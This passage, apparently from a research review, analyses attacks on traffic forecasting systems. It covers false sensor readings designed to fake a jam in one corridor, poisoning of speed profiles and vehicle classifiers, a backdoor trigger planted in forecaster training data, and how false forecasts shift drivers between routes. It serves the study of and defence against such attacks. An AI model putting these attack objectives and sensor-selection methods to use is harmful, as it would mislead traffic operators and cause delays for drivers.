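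Zhang disputes that, arguing that a real attacker has a local goal, such as making a rival route look slow, and can observe only part of the network. The criticism is mostly fair, although Zhang's comparison of earlier work wrongly lists the attack by Zhu and colleagues as white-box, when it used only queries. Later experiments have therefore given the attacker fewer sensors and less information, and they measure the error on a target corridor.

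## Can an attack ruin one corridor while the overall error looks normal?

It can, because a network-wide average gives each sensor very little weight. Suppose false data raises the forecast error by 30 mph at 5 of the 325 sensors in PEMS-BAY and leaves every other forecast unchanged. The network-wide error then rises by only

5 × 30 / 325 = 0.46 mph

In METR-LA, which has 207 sensors, the same attack would add 0.72 mph to the average. By comparison, Liu, Liu and Jiang's attack on about 32 sensors raised the PEMS-BAY average by about 4.2 mph.

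An alert operator might still notice the smaller attack. Graph WaveNet's usual error on PEMS-BAY is about 1.6 mph, so the 0.46 mph added by the attack raises it by nearly 30%. But the operator can only check a forecast against what the sensors report later, and the attacker controls some of those sensors. If the compromised sensors keep reporting low speeds, a false forecast of congestion will look partly right.

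The most direct test of such an attack is Zhang's July 2026 study. It measures the corridor error, the MAE over the target corridor alone, for five forecasters on three data sets.

### A weaker attacker with a narrower goal

Zhang changes five assumptions of the earlier experiments. The attacker doesn't know the deployed model, so they either train a surrogate on public data or send the deployed model a limited number of queries. They control only a few sensors. They see readings from only part of the network and have to estimate the rest. Their goal is local, such as clearing a road or sending traffic past a chosen place. The false readings can take any value a sensor could report, but together they should resemble real congestion.

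The threat model uses three sets of sensors: S_o, which the attacker can observe, S_a, which they can falsify, and S_t, the target corridor. The basic objective is to find the change δ to the readings that does the most damage in the corridor:

maximise over δ: Σ_{i ∈ S_t} ℓ(f(X + δ)_i, Y_i)

Here f(X + δ)_i is the forecast for sensor i after the attack, Y_i is the true future speed, and ℓ measures the gap between them. The change δ is zero at every sensor outside S_a. Errors elsewhere in the network don't count, so the attacker gains nothing by spreading the damage.

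The attacker can't know Y in advance, so Zhang's main attack pushes the forecast towards an invented traffic jam, y_jam:

minimise over δ: Σ_{i ∈ S_t} ℓ(f(X + δ)_i, y_jam) + λ₁‖δ‖₁ + λ₂R_sp(X + δ) + λ₃R_tm(X + δ)

The first term is small when the forecast is close to the jam. The other three are penalties that make the false readings harder to recognise, each weighted by its λ.

The sparsity penalty, ‖δ‖₁, adds up the sizes of all the changes. It steers the attack towards changing a few important readings and leaving the rest almost unchanged.

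R_sp adds up the gaps between each sensor's reading and the average of its neighbours' readings. Suppose seven segments in a row all run at 60 mph, and the attacker makes the middle one report 30. The gap is 30 mph at the middle segment and 15 mph at each segment beside it, for a total of 60. If the attacker also makes the two segments beside it report 45, the total falls to 30. The penalty is therefore lower for a slowdown that fades out along the road.

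R_tm does the same for time. For each sensor it adds up |Z_t − 2Z_{t−1} + Z_{t−2}|, where Z_t is the reading at step t, which measures how much the change in speed differs from one step to the next. The sum is 60 for a sudden drop with readings of 60, 60, 30 and 30, but 20 for a gradual one with readings of 60, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 30.

These terms only roughly describe real traffic. They are penalties rather than strict rules, so the attack can include an odd reading if it moves the forecast enough. Real jams also aren't always smooth, since speeds can drop sharply where moving traffic meets the back of a queue. Loops count vehicles as well as helping to measure speed, but the objective has no term for keeping the two consistent, so a false speed could contradict a true count from the same sensor.

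The attacker estimates the readings they can't see by choosing the values that differ least between connected sensors. If two unobserved segments lie between one at 60 mph and one at 30, and the connections are equally weighted, the estimates are 50 and 40. In Zhang's tests, a neural network trained to estimate the missing readings did no better on the speed data sets, though it helped most when the attacker saw very few sensors.

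### Corridor errors in five forecasters

Zhang ran two versions of the attack on a corridor of five connected sensors. One capped the change to each reading, as earlier studies did, and had no realism penalties. The other was the jam-shaped attack described above. Each table cell gives the corridor error under no attack, the capped attack and the jam-shaped attack, in that order.

| Forecaster | METR-LA (mph) | PEMS-BAY (mph) | PeMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 min) |
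|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 4.0 / 8.8 / 30.5 | 1.9 / 6.1 / 41.1 | 6.2 / 28.4 / 61.5 |
| STGCN | 5.9 / 27.0 / 29.7 | 2.1 / 8.2 / 47.3 | 7.1 / 90.5 / 64.8 |
| DCRNN | 3.8 / 26.4 / 41.2 | 2.0 / 29.0 / 56.5 | 6.2 / 152.7 / 102.5 |
| STTN | 4.7 / 10.3 / 29.3 | 2.1 / 5.5 / 40.2 | 6.5 / 35.6 / 36.9 |
| STAGGCN | 6.5 / 14.4 / 105.0 | 2.1 / 6.7 / 76.4 | 6.3 / 85.1 / 137.2 |

The capped attack at least doubled the corridor error in all 15 cases. The jam-shaped attack did more damage in 13 of them, all except STGCN and DCRNN on PeMS-D4. Zhang reports that the network-wide error barely changed. This is consistent with the arithmetic for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, where an extra 39.2 mph of error at five sensors adds 0.6 mph to the network-wide average.

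Two of the speed errors are too large to come from usable forecasts. STAGGCN's corridor error on METR-LA was 105 mph, but the attack was pushing predicted speeds down and freeway traffic rarely exceeds 70 or 80 mph, so the model must have been predicting negative speeds or unrealistically high ones. The 76.4 mph error on PEMS-BAY probably has the same cause. A service that replaced negative predictions with zero would reduce both errors, but a forecast of zero on an open freeway would still be badly wrong.

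These results also assume a stronger attacker than the threat model describes. Both attacks in the table are white-box, and the jam-shaped one falsifies the five corridor sensors and every sensor directly connected to them. The average sensor had 14 connections in the Los Angeles graph that Zhu and colleagues used, so an attacker on a graph that dense might need access to 20 or more sensors. The sparsity penalty keeps most of the extra changes small, but the attacker must control a sensor to change its reading even slightly. The extra sensors may also explain part of the jam-shaped attack's advantage. If their forecasts also go wrong, the attack becomes easier to see in the average. Another 20 sensors with an extra error of 10 mph each would double the 0.6 mph.

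Most of the damage is also at sensors the attacker controls. This is as expected, because a forecaster has to rely heavily on a sensor's own recent readings to predict traffic there. Zhang's definition also covers targets the attacker can only affect through neighbouring sensors, but the corridor results don't measure that harder case separately.

### A false slowdown of 10 mph

In the case study, Zhang attacked Graph WaveNet's forecast for a five-sensor freeway corridor in PEMS-BAY. The false readings modestly lowered the reported speed, from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, while traffic was actually moving at 68.1 mph. The forecast fell to 31 mph. Zhang also attacked a version of the model that had been trained on falsified inputs to reduce such errors, a method called adversarial training, and that forecast fell to 53.9 mph.

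| | Speed (mph) | Time to drive five miles (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| True traffic | 68.1 | 4.4 |
| False readings | 58.6 | 5.1 |
| Forecast, adversarially trained model | 53.9 | 5.6 |
| Forecast, undefended model | 31 | 9.7 |

The forecaster greatly amplified the effect of the false readings. The undefended forecast added 5.3 minutes to the trip, while a service using the readings directly would have added about 0.7.

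The paper reports a 26% increase in travel time and describes it as enough to trigger rerouting. That percentage matches the adversarially trained model, whose forecast adds about 1.2 minutes. For the undefended model, the increase is about 120%. If the best alternative takes three minutes longer than the freeway, only the undefended model's forecast makes the alternative look faster.

Zhang didn't simulate route choice or drivers' responses, so the rerouting is an inference from the forecast. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) addresses routing more directly. It models an attacker who misleads a routing system while keeping the false data within the range of normal variation, and it tries to detect the attack from the travel times observed on each road.

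It is unclear why readings of 58.6 mph should produce a forecast of 31 mph. Zhang describes the readings as resembling the start of a jam, and the model could well have learned that a gentle slowdown across several sensors often comes before a severe one. But if every real slowdown of this size led to a forecast of 31 mph, the model's ordinary corridor error could hardly be as low as 1.9 mph. The false readings must have differed from most real slowdowns in some way that affected the forecast. Zhang's own detector also separated attacks from real congestion almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can't reject such readings without also rejecting real jams. The readings would probably fool a person looking at a speed chart, but that is easier than fooling a detector.

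### Does the attacker need to know the model?

Zhang concludes that access to sensors matters more than knowledge of the model, and the evidence mostly supports this. When Zhang designed false readings on one forecaster and used them against another, the corridor error rose in all 60 combinations of surrogate, target and data set, though by less than in the white-box attacks. The increases stayed about the same when the attacker had to estimate the unseen readings, but across some 400 variations of the attack, seeing more of the network generally helped. More optimisation steps helped only up to about 20 to 40.

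Besides choosing well-connected or random sensors, Zhang tested two other ways to pick the five. One ranks sensors by saliency, calculated on a surrogate model, and the other builds a connected corridor from a starting sensor. The table shows the error in mph after the attack.

| How the attacker chose sensors | Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | STGCN, METR-LA | STGCN, PEMS-BAY |
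|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most connections | 9.7 | 5.2 | 40.2 | 13.4 |
| Highest saliency | 8.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 | 11.0 |
| Connected corridor | 8.0 | 6.2 | 38.3 | 12.0 |
| At random | 8.4 | 7.0 | 29.7 | 12.0 |

Choosing sensors by saliency requires a trained surrogate model, but it was not the best method in any of the four settings. Counting connections on a public map beat it in three of them, and random choice also beat it in three. Operators therefore can't rely on keeping the model secret to hide the vulnerable sensors.

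But the comparison doesn't show how best to attack a given road, because each method chose which sensors to falsify and Zhang measured the error at those same sensors. An attacker who wants to lower the forecast speed on one particular freeway can't switch to a better-connected one. Speeds at some sensors are also harder to forecast even without an attack, which could account for differences of a mile or two per hour. The choice of corridor seems to matter as much as the method. The capped attack on STGCN in METR-LA produced an error of 27.0 mph in the main results, but 38.3 mph on one corridor in this comparison.

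Knowing the model may matter so little because an attacker who wants a road to look slow already knows to report low speeds. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) found that, at a simulated junction, an attacker who always reported the longest feasible queue did as well as one with a surrogate model of the signal controller. The equivalent test for forecasts would use a fake slowdown with no optimisation, but none of Zhang's four methods is that simple.

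*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) also reports that attackers can easily build attacks without knowing the forecasting model, for a different family of models. In one of its tests on San Francisco traffic data, an attack raised the error nearly sixfold, from 0.012 to 0.069. Those attacks aimed to make the forecast as wrong as possible, and the paper leaves steering it to a chosen false value for future work. *Fre-CW* (2025) tries to push a time-series forecast towards a sequence the attacker has chosen, much as Zhang's attack pushes it towards a jam.

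### Are recurrent forecasters sturdier or more fragile?

A recurrent model processes the history one step at a time and carries a summary forward. Zhu and colleagues advised operators that recurrent forecasters are generally more robust than attention-based ones, but Zhang called the recurrent DCRNN the most vulnerable of the five models.

Zhang's own results are less clear. Under the capped attack, DCRNN had the largest error on PEMS-BAY and PeMS-D4, but STGCN had a slightly larger error than DCRNN on METR-LA. Under the jam-shaped attack, STAGGCN had the largest error on all three data sets and DCRNN the second largest. STAGGCN's result seems to support Zhu and colleagues because it uses attention, but STTN also uses attention and had the smallest error on all three.

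The two studies tested different recurrent models in different ways. Zhu and colleagues used T-GCN to predict only five minutes ahead, while Zhang used DCRNN to predict an hour ahead. DCRNN feeds each prediction into the next, so an early error can grow over 12 steps, which can't happen in a single five-minute forecast. Zhu and colleagues measured how far forecasts moved across a whole city, using an attack that had to estimate gradients from queries. Zhang had exact gradients and measured the error in one corridor. The only forecaster in both studies was STGCN, which is neither recurrent nor primarily based on attention.

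Zhu and colleagues compare very few models. Their attention-based example, A3T-GCN, is also recurrent, because it adds attention to a recurrent model much like T-GCN.

Other experiments suggest that the particular model matters more than the family. Under Poudel and Li's attack, DCRNN's error rose by about twice the percentage that GCGRNN's did, though both are recurrent graph models. In *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models*, Ali, Butt and colleagues (2023) found T-GCN the most robust of three models, even though their attacker was steering the forecast towards a chosen target, so the attacker's goal is less likely to explain the disagreement. Their T-GCN also predicted only one step ahead, which fits the idea that DCRNN's weakness comes from feeding its predictions back in. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but comparing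 the errors in DCRNN's five-minute and one-hour forecasts under attack would be a good start.

Choosing the forecaster with the best ordinary accuracy doesn't ensure robustness either. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) compared four models, including DCRNN, as more sensors went missing, and the most accurate model with complete data was not the most robust. A missing reading is much easier to handle than a false one, though, because the operator can see that it is missing.

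### Could anyone produce these readings on a real road?

False readings that look plausible at one moment can be impossible to deliver over an hour. Each reading feeds 12 successive forecasts, but most attacks generate the false data separately for each forecast, so the 5:00 reading may have to be 50 mph for one forecast and 56 mph for the next. An attacker who controls only the sensor can't change the 5:00 reading after the sensor has reported it.

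Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, tested attacks on four forecasters using Californian road-occupancy data. They changed each reading by at most 10% and allowed only one false value per reading. Under these limits, eight existing attacks had little effect, ranging from a 1.0% fall to a 3.1% rise in mean squared error when averaged over the four models. Against one model, several of them made the forecasts slightly better. An attack designed for the single-value rule raised the error by 9.5%, or by about 2% when it was designed on a different model from the one attacked.

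The test put the older attacks at a disadvantage because it randomly kept one of their conflicting values for each reading. The 10% limit also made every attack weaker than Zhang's. But Zhang's objective has the same gap, because its smoothness penalty applies within one history window and it does not require the next forecast's window to contain the same false values. An attacker interested in a single forecast could plan an hour of readings in advance, but would have to guess how the real traffic would develop. Keeping a corridor's forecast wrong throughout a rush hour would be harder than the corridor errors suggest.

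An attacker may not need to falsify every reading. *INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) presents a real-time attack on time-series forecasts that stores only a limited amount of past data and acts only when the model is confident and the expected damage is large. The attack multiplied the prediction error by up to 2.42 while acting in fewer than 10% of time steps.

Ali and colleagues added a second physical requirement. They used half-hourly counts of movements between the squares of a 32 × 32 grid over Beijing. Anyone who enters a square must have left a nearby one, so the inflow to a square can't exceed the total outflow from the squares around it. Standard attacks broke this rule and rewrote past readings, so simple checks caught all of them while rejecting at most 0.5% of genuine data. Ali and colleagues then built an attack that met both requirements by adding the same changes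 at every time step and matching each false arrival with a false departure. More than 99.7% of its inputs passed the checks.

Power grids have a similar problem. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) notes that false data consistent with a grid's governing equations can shift the estimate of its state without triggering the usual error check. Physical rules therefore exclude careless attacks but not those designed to satisfy the rules.

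Producing the false data physically was harder than getting it past the checks. In another test by Ali and colleagues, the attacker couldn't edit the data and had to move real devices around the city. They could add devices to a square but not remove other people's. With limits of 500 to 15,000 devices and at most 20 queries, the attacker had much less control over the forecast, and the researchers concluded that a successful attack would need an impractically large number of devices.

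This is consistent with Zhang, because the two attackers have different kinds of access. An attacker who has taken over a road sensor decides what it reports, however many cars pass, while one with a fleet of phones can only add data to everyone else's, which may change very little on a busy road. Zhang's results are therefore a warning mainly for agencies whose forecasts depend on a few fixed sensors per corridor.

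## What happens when the data used to train or calibrate the model is false?

A training-time attack changes the model's parameters or the historical averages it uses. These stay wrong even after the operator deletes the false records, so the operator also has to retrain the model without those records.

An attacker can sometimes corrupt training data without breaking into an archive. With Uber's weekly retraining or Google's 17-week averages, false readings sent at run time can become training data without further effort by the attacker, unless the operator finds and removes them first.

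### A false week in a Monday profile

Suppose traffic on a road moves at 60 mph at 8 a.m. every Monday, and the operator's Monday profile is the average of the most recent Mondays. For one week, an attacker falsifies the road's data to show 30 mph.

| Mondays in the average | Profile after the false week | Error | Time until the false Monday drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.5 mph | 7.5 mph | 4 weeks |
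| 8 | 56.3 mph | 3.8 mph | 8 weeks |
| 17 | 58.2 mph | 1.8 mph | 17 weeks |

With four Mondays in the average, a forecast that relied on the profile would add about 43 seconds to the predicted time of a five-mile trip for a month. Averaging over more weeks makes the error smaller but also makes it last longer, so the error multiplied by its duration is the same in all three rows. An attacker would have to repeat the false readings for many weeks to cause a large error.

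A false profile would mainly affect forecasts for the later parts of a long trip. It therefore partly complements a run-time attack, which does the most damage to forecasts for the next few minutes.

Many neural forecasters have no explicit profile. They learn by comparing their forecasts with what the sensors reported next, so a false reading can serve both as an input and as the target, the value the model is trained to predict. With 12 steps of history and 12 steps of forecast, each reading appears in up to 24 training examples, 12 times in each role. If a sensor falsely reports a steady 30 mph, the inputs and targets agree, and the model learns that slow traffic tends to stay slow, which is true. A steady false slowdown therefore probably harms such a model less than it harms a historical average. The operator may miss the damage, because a model that reproduces the false readings will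 score well in any test that uses recordings from the same sensor.

### Finding the most damaging change

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, developed a general method for choosing which records to falsify. It treats the attack as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

Inner problem: ŷ(x) = the parameters y that minimise g₀(x, y), within set limits on y

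Outer problem: choose x to maximise G(x, ŷ(x)), subject to |x − x̄| ≤ δ

The inner problem is the operator's ordinary model fitting, where x is the data, y the model's parameters and g₀ the fitting error. The outer problem is the attacker's, who starts from the true data x̄ and may change it by at most δ. G measures the attacker's success, for example by how far the fitted result has moved from the correct one. The attacker can influence the parameters only through the data, so they have to find data that makes the operator's fitting procedure produce the wrong answer.

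To avoid refitting the model for every possible change, the attacker needs to know how the fit responds to a small one. The study first checks that the fit is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some fixed number K satisfies

|ŷ(x) − ŷ(x̄)| ≤ K |x − x̄|

K limits how far the parameters can move for a given change in the data. If K is 2, changing the data by 0.1 can move the parameters by at most 0.2. A very large K is a warning sign. In a deliberately unrealistic regression with ten data points, moving one point by 1 changed the fitted slope from 1,960 to −206. A modest K limits the damage from each change but doesn't make a model safe. Both traffic models the study attacked had passed the check.

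The attacker next looks for the most damaging direction in which to move each data point. Attackers usually calculate a gradient, but limits on the parameters can make this impossible. A parameter at its limit can move only one way, so its response to changes in the data has a kink. A follow-up paper, *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives a simple example in which the fitted value is |x| and the attacker wants to maximise x + 2|x|. At x = 0 this function has no single slope. It rises by 3 for each unit moved to the right and by 1 for each unit to the left. The attacker compares these one-sided rates, called semi-derivatives, and moves right because the function rises faster that way.

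In the full attack, the attacker calculates the semi-derivatives for every data point, picks the point with the largest effect, moves it slightly in the most harmful direction, refits the model, and then repeats these steps.

### One method, two kinds of attack

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a queue estimator and a vehicle classifier, and call both attacks data poisoning. Three of the same researchers, Wang, Wang and Ban, use the term in their survey *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* for data falsified either during training or in real time, and concede that this is "a little abuse of the terminology". The 2025 follow-up also describes the attacks by Zhu and colleagues and by Liu, Liu and Jiang as poisoning, although those attacks falsified the inputs of finished models.

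The queue estimator is closer to a case of false data at run time, because it fits a new line in every signal cycle. It uses the time each vehicle arrives at a junction and how long it takes to get through. If four vehicles arrive at 0, 10, 20 and 30 seconds and report delays of 30, 20, 10 and 0 seconds, the fitted line reaches zero at 30 seconds. The estimated queue length is proportional to that time. If the last vehicle reports a delay of 4 seconds instead of 0, the line reaches zero at 33.2 seconds, and the estimated queue grows by 11%. If the second vehicle adds four seconds to its delay instead, the line reaches zero at 30.4 seconds. The study likewise found that vehicles at the head or tail of the queue had the most influence.

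To keep the false data plausible, the attack preserved the order of the vehicles and a minimum gap between them, and the fitted slope had to imply a realistic discharge rate. The slope reached its limit in the 13th round. After that, gradient attacks that ignored the limit became less effective and sometimes reversed part of their earlier progress, while the semi-derivative attack kept making progress, but more slowly. Three standard methods for fitting data that may contain outliers or poisoned points failed to correct the estimate. However, Wang (2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, detected attacks on queue estimation by using secured roadside data.

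The study also fed the false estimates to an adaptive signal controller at a simulated junction. Total delay rose by 8% on average in medium traffic and by 15% in heavy traffic. It didn't change in light traffic, because no queue formed. Unlike most attack studies, this one measured delay to simulated vehicles, but its results provide little evidence about lasting damage. The estimator fits a new line in the next cycle, so the attacker has to keep supplying false data.

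The attack on the vehicle classifier changes the training data itself. The classifier is a support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary between two groups of examples. It separates cars from trucks by how much their acceleration and deceleration vary in GPS records. Trained on true data, it gave these two features weights of −11.2 and −2.5, so it relied mainly on acceleration. The attacker wanted to make the weights equal and did so with small changes to six training records. Random noise had almost no effect.

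The experiment also showed a trade-off between speed and concealment. When the attack worked by adding records, the semi-derivative method needed nine records, while an earlier method needed only four. Standard anomaly detectors caught all four of the earlier method's records but none of the semi-derivative method's nine.

In the 2025 study, changing four records was enough to equalise the weights of a similar model that predicts lane changes. Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, each round of the attack shrinks the remaining gap to any target model the attacker can reach:

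gap after the next round ≤ (1 − σ/L) × current gap

Here σ and L are lower and upper limits on how sharply the attacker's objective curves. If σ/L is 0.1, the gap falls below a tenth of its original size within 22 rounds. The proof assumes that the data determines a single best model. This is often untrue of neural networks, so the proof doesn't cover the forecasters in the earlier sections.

Both studies judged the attacks on classifiers by how much the weights changed. A classifier with equal weights may still label most vehicles correctly, and neither study measured the effect on traffic. The attacker also knew the model and all its training data. Any malicious user can send false data to a crowdsourced service, as the 2025 paper says, but an ordinary user can't see everyone else's records to work out which six to change.

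### A planted pattern that triggers a chosen forecast

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then produces the output the attacker chose. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such an attack on models that forecast many related series at once, such as the readings from a network of traffic sensors. *BadTime* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind.

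The attacker inserts two sequences into the archive, one right after the other. The first is the trigger, which lasts four time steps (20 minutes in the traffic data). The second is the pattern the attacker wants the model to forecast, which lasts seven steps (35 minutes). Because the model is trained to predict what came next in the recorded data, it learns to forecast the planted pattern after the trigger.

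Lin and colleagues found that moments are easiest to poison when a normally trained model already forecasts them badly. Their method ranks the moments in the archive by forecast error and poisons the 3% with the largest errors. A small neural network generates a size-limited trigger for each of these moments from the readings before it. The method alternates between training this network and training a surrogate forecaster, so that the triggers keep working as the forecaster learns from them.

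The attack targeted 30% of the sensors. The 3% of moments poisoned understates the amount of false data, because each poisoned moment involves 11 consecutive readings. If none of these sequences overlapped, about a third of the time steps at those sensors would contain false data, which is nearly 10% of readings across all sensors. Overlaps would reduce this share, and the attack still worked with half as many poisoned moments.

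The next table shows results for three Californian data sets, averaged over three forecasters and measured in vehicles per five minutes. Ordinary error is the MAE on true readings. Distance from the pattern is the average gap between the forecast and the planted pattern, so a small number means the attack worked.

| | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, clean training | 17.3 | 24.3 | 19.3 |
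| Ordinary error, backdoored model | 18.2 | 22.6 | 19.7 |
| Distance from the pattern, clean training | 35.6 | 46.8 | 40.7 |
| Distance from the pattern, random triggers | 22.0 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Distance from the pattern, designed triggers | 17.5 | 26.2 | 21.5 |

On PEMS03, the backdoored models followed the planted pattern about as closely as they normally follow real traffic. Their error on ordinary traffic hardly changed, so a routine accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Two anomaly detectors run on the poisoned archives did little better than guessing.

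The paper reports that the attack cut the distance from the pattern by 51%, 44% and 53%, although its averages imply 47% for PEMS08. These percentages exaggerate the value of the trigger design because they compare the attack with a clean model that received no trigger. Random triggers with the same planted pattern achieved about three-quarters of the reduction on PEMS03 and four-fifths on PEMS04, but less than a third on PEMS08. On the first two data sets, an attacker who could write to the archive would need little skill to plant a fairly effective backdoor.

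Using the backdoor is harder than planting it, because the trigger has to appear in the live readings. Putting it in 30% of the sensors in a 307-sensor network means falsifying 92 of them. Zhang's run-time attacks caused large errors in a corridor while falsifying far fewer sensors, so an attacker with that much live access may not need a backdoor. The backdoor's main advantage is control over the shape of the forecast. The three forecasters were general time-series models with no road graph, so the results may not carry over to graph-based models.

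Both this attack and a later one, TDBA, cover at most 12 forecast steps, or an hour of traffic at five-minute intervals. *BadTime* extends backdoors to 720 steps, which would be two and a half days at the same interval.

### Does the poison work on a different forecaster?

An attacker who doesn't know the operator's model has to design the false data using a surrogate model. Demontis, Melis and colleagues note in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that earlier experiments had shown attacks carrying over from one model to another, but the reasons were poorly understood. In research outside traffic, poisoned data can lose much of its effect when the victim's learning algorithm differs from the surrogate's.

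Lin and colleagues tested whether triggers designed on one forecaster, FEDformer, would also work on another, TimesNet, when it was trained on the poisoned PEMS03 data. The distance between TimesNet's forecasts and the planted pattern fell from 28.6 to 20.8 vehicles per five minutes for a cone, from 29.3 to 22.0 for an upward trend, and from 33.1 to 21.0 for a rise followed by a fall. Random triggers didn't reduce the distance for any of the three patterns, so the trigger design did carry over to TimesNet. TimesNet's ordinary error rose by only 0.6 to 1.2.

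For the cone, the reduction was 27% on TimesNet and 65% on FEDformer. Random triggers worked almost as well as designed ones on FEDformer, so the gap may exist because FEDformer is easier to backdoor, rather than because the attack weakened in the transfer. Results from one pair of models on one data set can't show how often poison transfers between traffic forecasters.

### What access does each attack need?

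| Attack | Access needed to plant the false data | Access needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| False week in a speed profile | A sensor on the road, or enough of the phones travelling on it | None |
| Altered vehicle classifier | A few vehicles' training records, plus full knowledge of the model and data | None |
| Backdoor in a forecaster | The archive, or many sensors for a long time | Live control of the targeted sensors |

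An attacker who controls sensors could in principle plant a backdoor without editing the archive, by having the sensors report the trigger and then the pattern in real time. But they would have to choose the moments in advance, whereas someone editing the archive can look back and pick the moments the model forecast worst.

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes attackers' methods as having "already been conducted in practice", but the phrase refers to demonstrations of the potential damage. Examples include false satellite-positioning signals, replayed lidar data and lights that blind cameras. The example of a training-time attack involves altered traffic signs in the data used to train a vehicle's vision system. None of these examples is a real case of someone poisoning a working traffic forecaster. The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, since an operator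 could easily mistake a poisoned speed profile for the result of a faulty sensor or a few weeks of roadworks.

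## When does a wrong forecast turn into real congestion?

The same wrong forecast can cause a long jam in one place and slightly faster traffic in another. The result depends on how much spare capacity the alternative road has, how many drivers believe the forecast, how large the error is, how long it lasts, and how soon accurate readings correct it.

### Two roads and 4,000 drivers

Suppose 4,000 drivers an hour travel between two towns. They can take a highway, which takes 10 + 0.005x minutes when x drivers use it, or a local road, which takes 15 + 0.02y minutes when y drivers use it. Each extra driver adds four times as much travel time on the local road as on the highway.

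If everyone knows the travel times, drivers switch to the faster road until both take equally long. This is called the user equilibrium, or Wardrop equilibrium. Here, 3,400 drivers take the highway and 600 take the local road, and every trip takes 27 minutes. The total travel time is 4,000 × 27 = 108,000 vehicle-minutes.

Now suppose an app falsely adds 10 minutes to the highway's time and every driver believes it. Drivers switch until the times on the app are equal:

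20 + 0.005x = 15 + 0.02y

This leaves 3,000 drivers on the highway and 1,000 on the local road. The app shows 35 minutes for both, although the highway really takes 25. *On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games* (2022) treats such attacks as a game in which the attacker moves first and the drivers then settle into an equilibrium based on false data.

| What drivers believe | Drivers on highway | Drivers on local road | True highway time (min) | True local time (min) | Total (vehicle-minutes) |
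|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3,400 | 600 | 27 | 27 | 108,000 |
| Highway is 2.5 minutes slower than it is | 3,300 | 700 | 26.5 | 29 | 107,750 |
| Highway is 10 minutes slower than it is | 3,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 35 | 110,000 |
| Highway is 10 minutes faster than it is | 3,800 | 200 | 29 | 19 | 114,000 |
| Highway is closed (30% believe it) | 2,800 | 1,200 | 24 | 39 | 114,000 |
| Highway is closed (all believe it) | 0 | 4,000 | – | 95 | 380,000 |

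The false 10-minute delay raises total travel time by less than 2%. Drivers on the local road need 35 minutes instead of 27, but the 3,000 on the highway each save two minutes.

The false 2.5-minute delay even reduces the total, because drivers at user equilibrium ignore how much they slow each other down. With 3,400 drivers on the highway, one more costs the others 17 minutes between them. On the local road, with 600 drivers, one more costs the others only 12. Moving a few drivers to the local road therefore saves time overall, and the best split is 3,300 and 700. For any other split,

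total = 107,750 + 0.025 × (x − 3,300)²

A false delay of five minutes leaves the total unchanged at 108,000, but beyond that the harm grows at an increasing rate. A false delay of 5.3 minutes, which is what Zhang's false jam added to a five-mile freeway trip, would raise the total on these two roads by only about 0.06%. Making the highway look 10 minutes faster does three times as much harm as making it look 10 minutes slower, because too many drivers already use it.

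### Google's ten-city experiment

The routing experiment that Arora and Kreidieh describe resembles the 2.5-minute false delay. Google penalized road segments with recurring bottlenecks or dense peak traffic, so its software preferred alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road.

On some days, the altered routing applied to the whole city. Comparing individual trips on the same day would have been less reliable, because a driver who leaves a crowded road also speeds it up for drivers in the comparison group. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues had this problem in their simulations for *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, and expected it to make the measured differences too small.

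The results appeared in *Nature Cities* in July 2026. Rerouting under 2% of trips raised median speeds by around 2% on the targeted segments and by around 0.35% across all affected segments, despite extra traffic on some of them. At the morning and afternoon peaks, the rise across all affected segments was 0.5%. Fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5% to 1.0% on the targeted segments. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, and drivers who didn't use the app also benefited.

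The experiment doesn't measure the effect of a hostile change, but for very small changes, the harm from pushing drivers the wrong way may be similar in size to the benefit from pushing them the right way. On the two roads, making the highway look one minute slower saves 160 vehicle-minutes, while making it look one minute faster adds 240. Larger false changes don't follow this pattern.

### False closures and the share who believe them

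A false delay diverts drivers only until the detour looks equally slow, whereas a false closure keeps diverting them because the app no longer offers the closed road. False closures have appeared on navigation apps in Scotland and Germany.

If 30% of the 4,000 drivers use an app that shows the highway as closed, those 1,200 drivers take the local road and need 39 minutes. Each of them loses 12 minutes, while the other 2,800 drivers save three minutes each.

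This result assumes that the drivers without the app know the true times and all take the highway, but in the first hour they may not. If 30% of the drivers on each road use the app, 420 drivers without it would still take the local road out of habit. The local road would then carry 1,620 drivers and take about 47 minutes, and total travel time would be about 129,000 vehicle-minutes instead of 114,000.

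The effect of a false closure depends heavily on how many drivers believe it. If 15% do, nothing changes once the other drivers have adjusted, because they leave the local road as the believers arrive. The total is still 108,000 at 20%, but it rises to 150,000 at 50% and 380,000 at 100%. The false 10-minute delay puts 1,000 drivers on the local road whether 25% or 100% believe it, because once 1,000 are there, the app shows no reason for more to switch.

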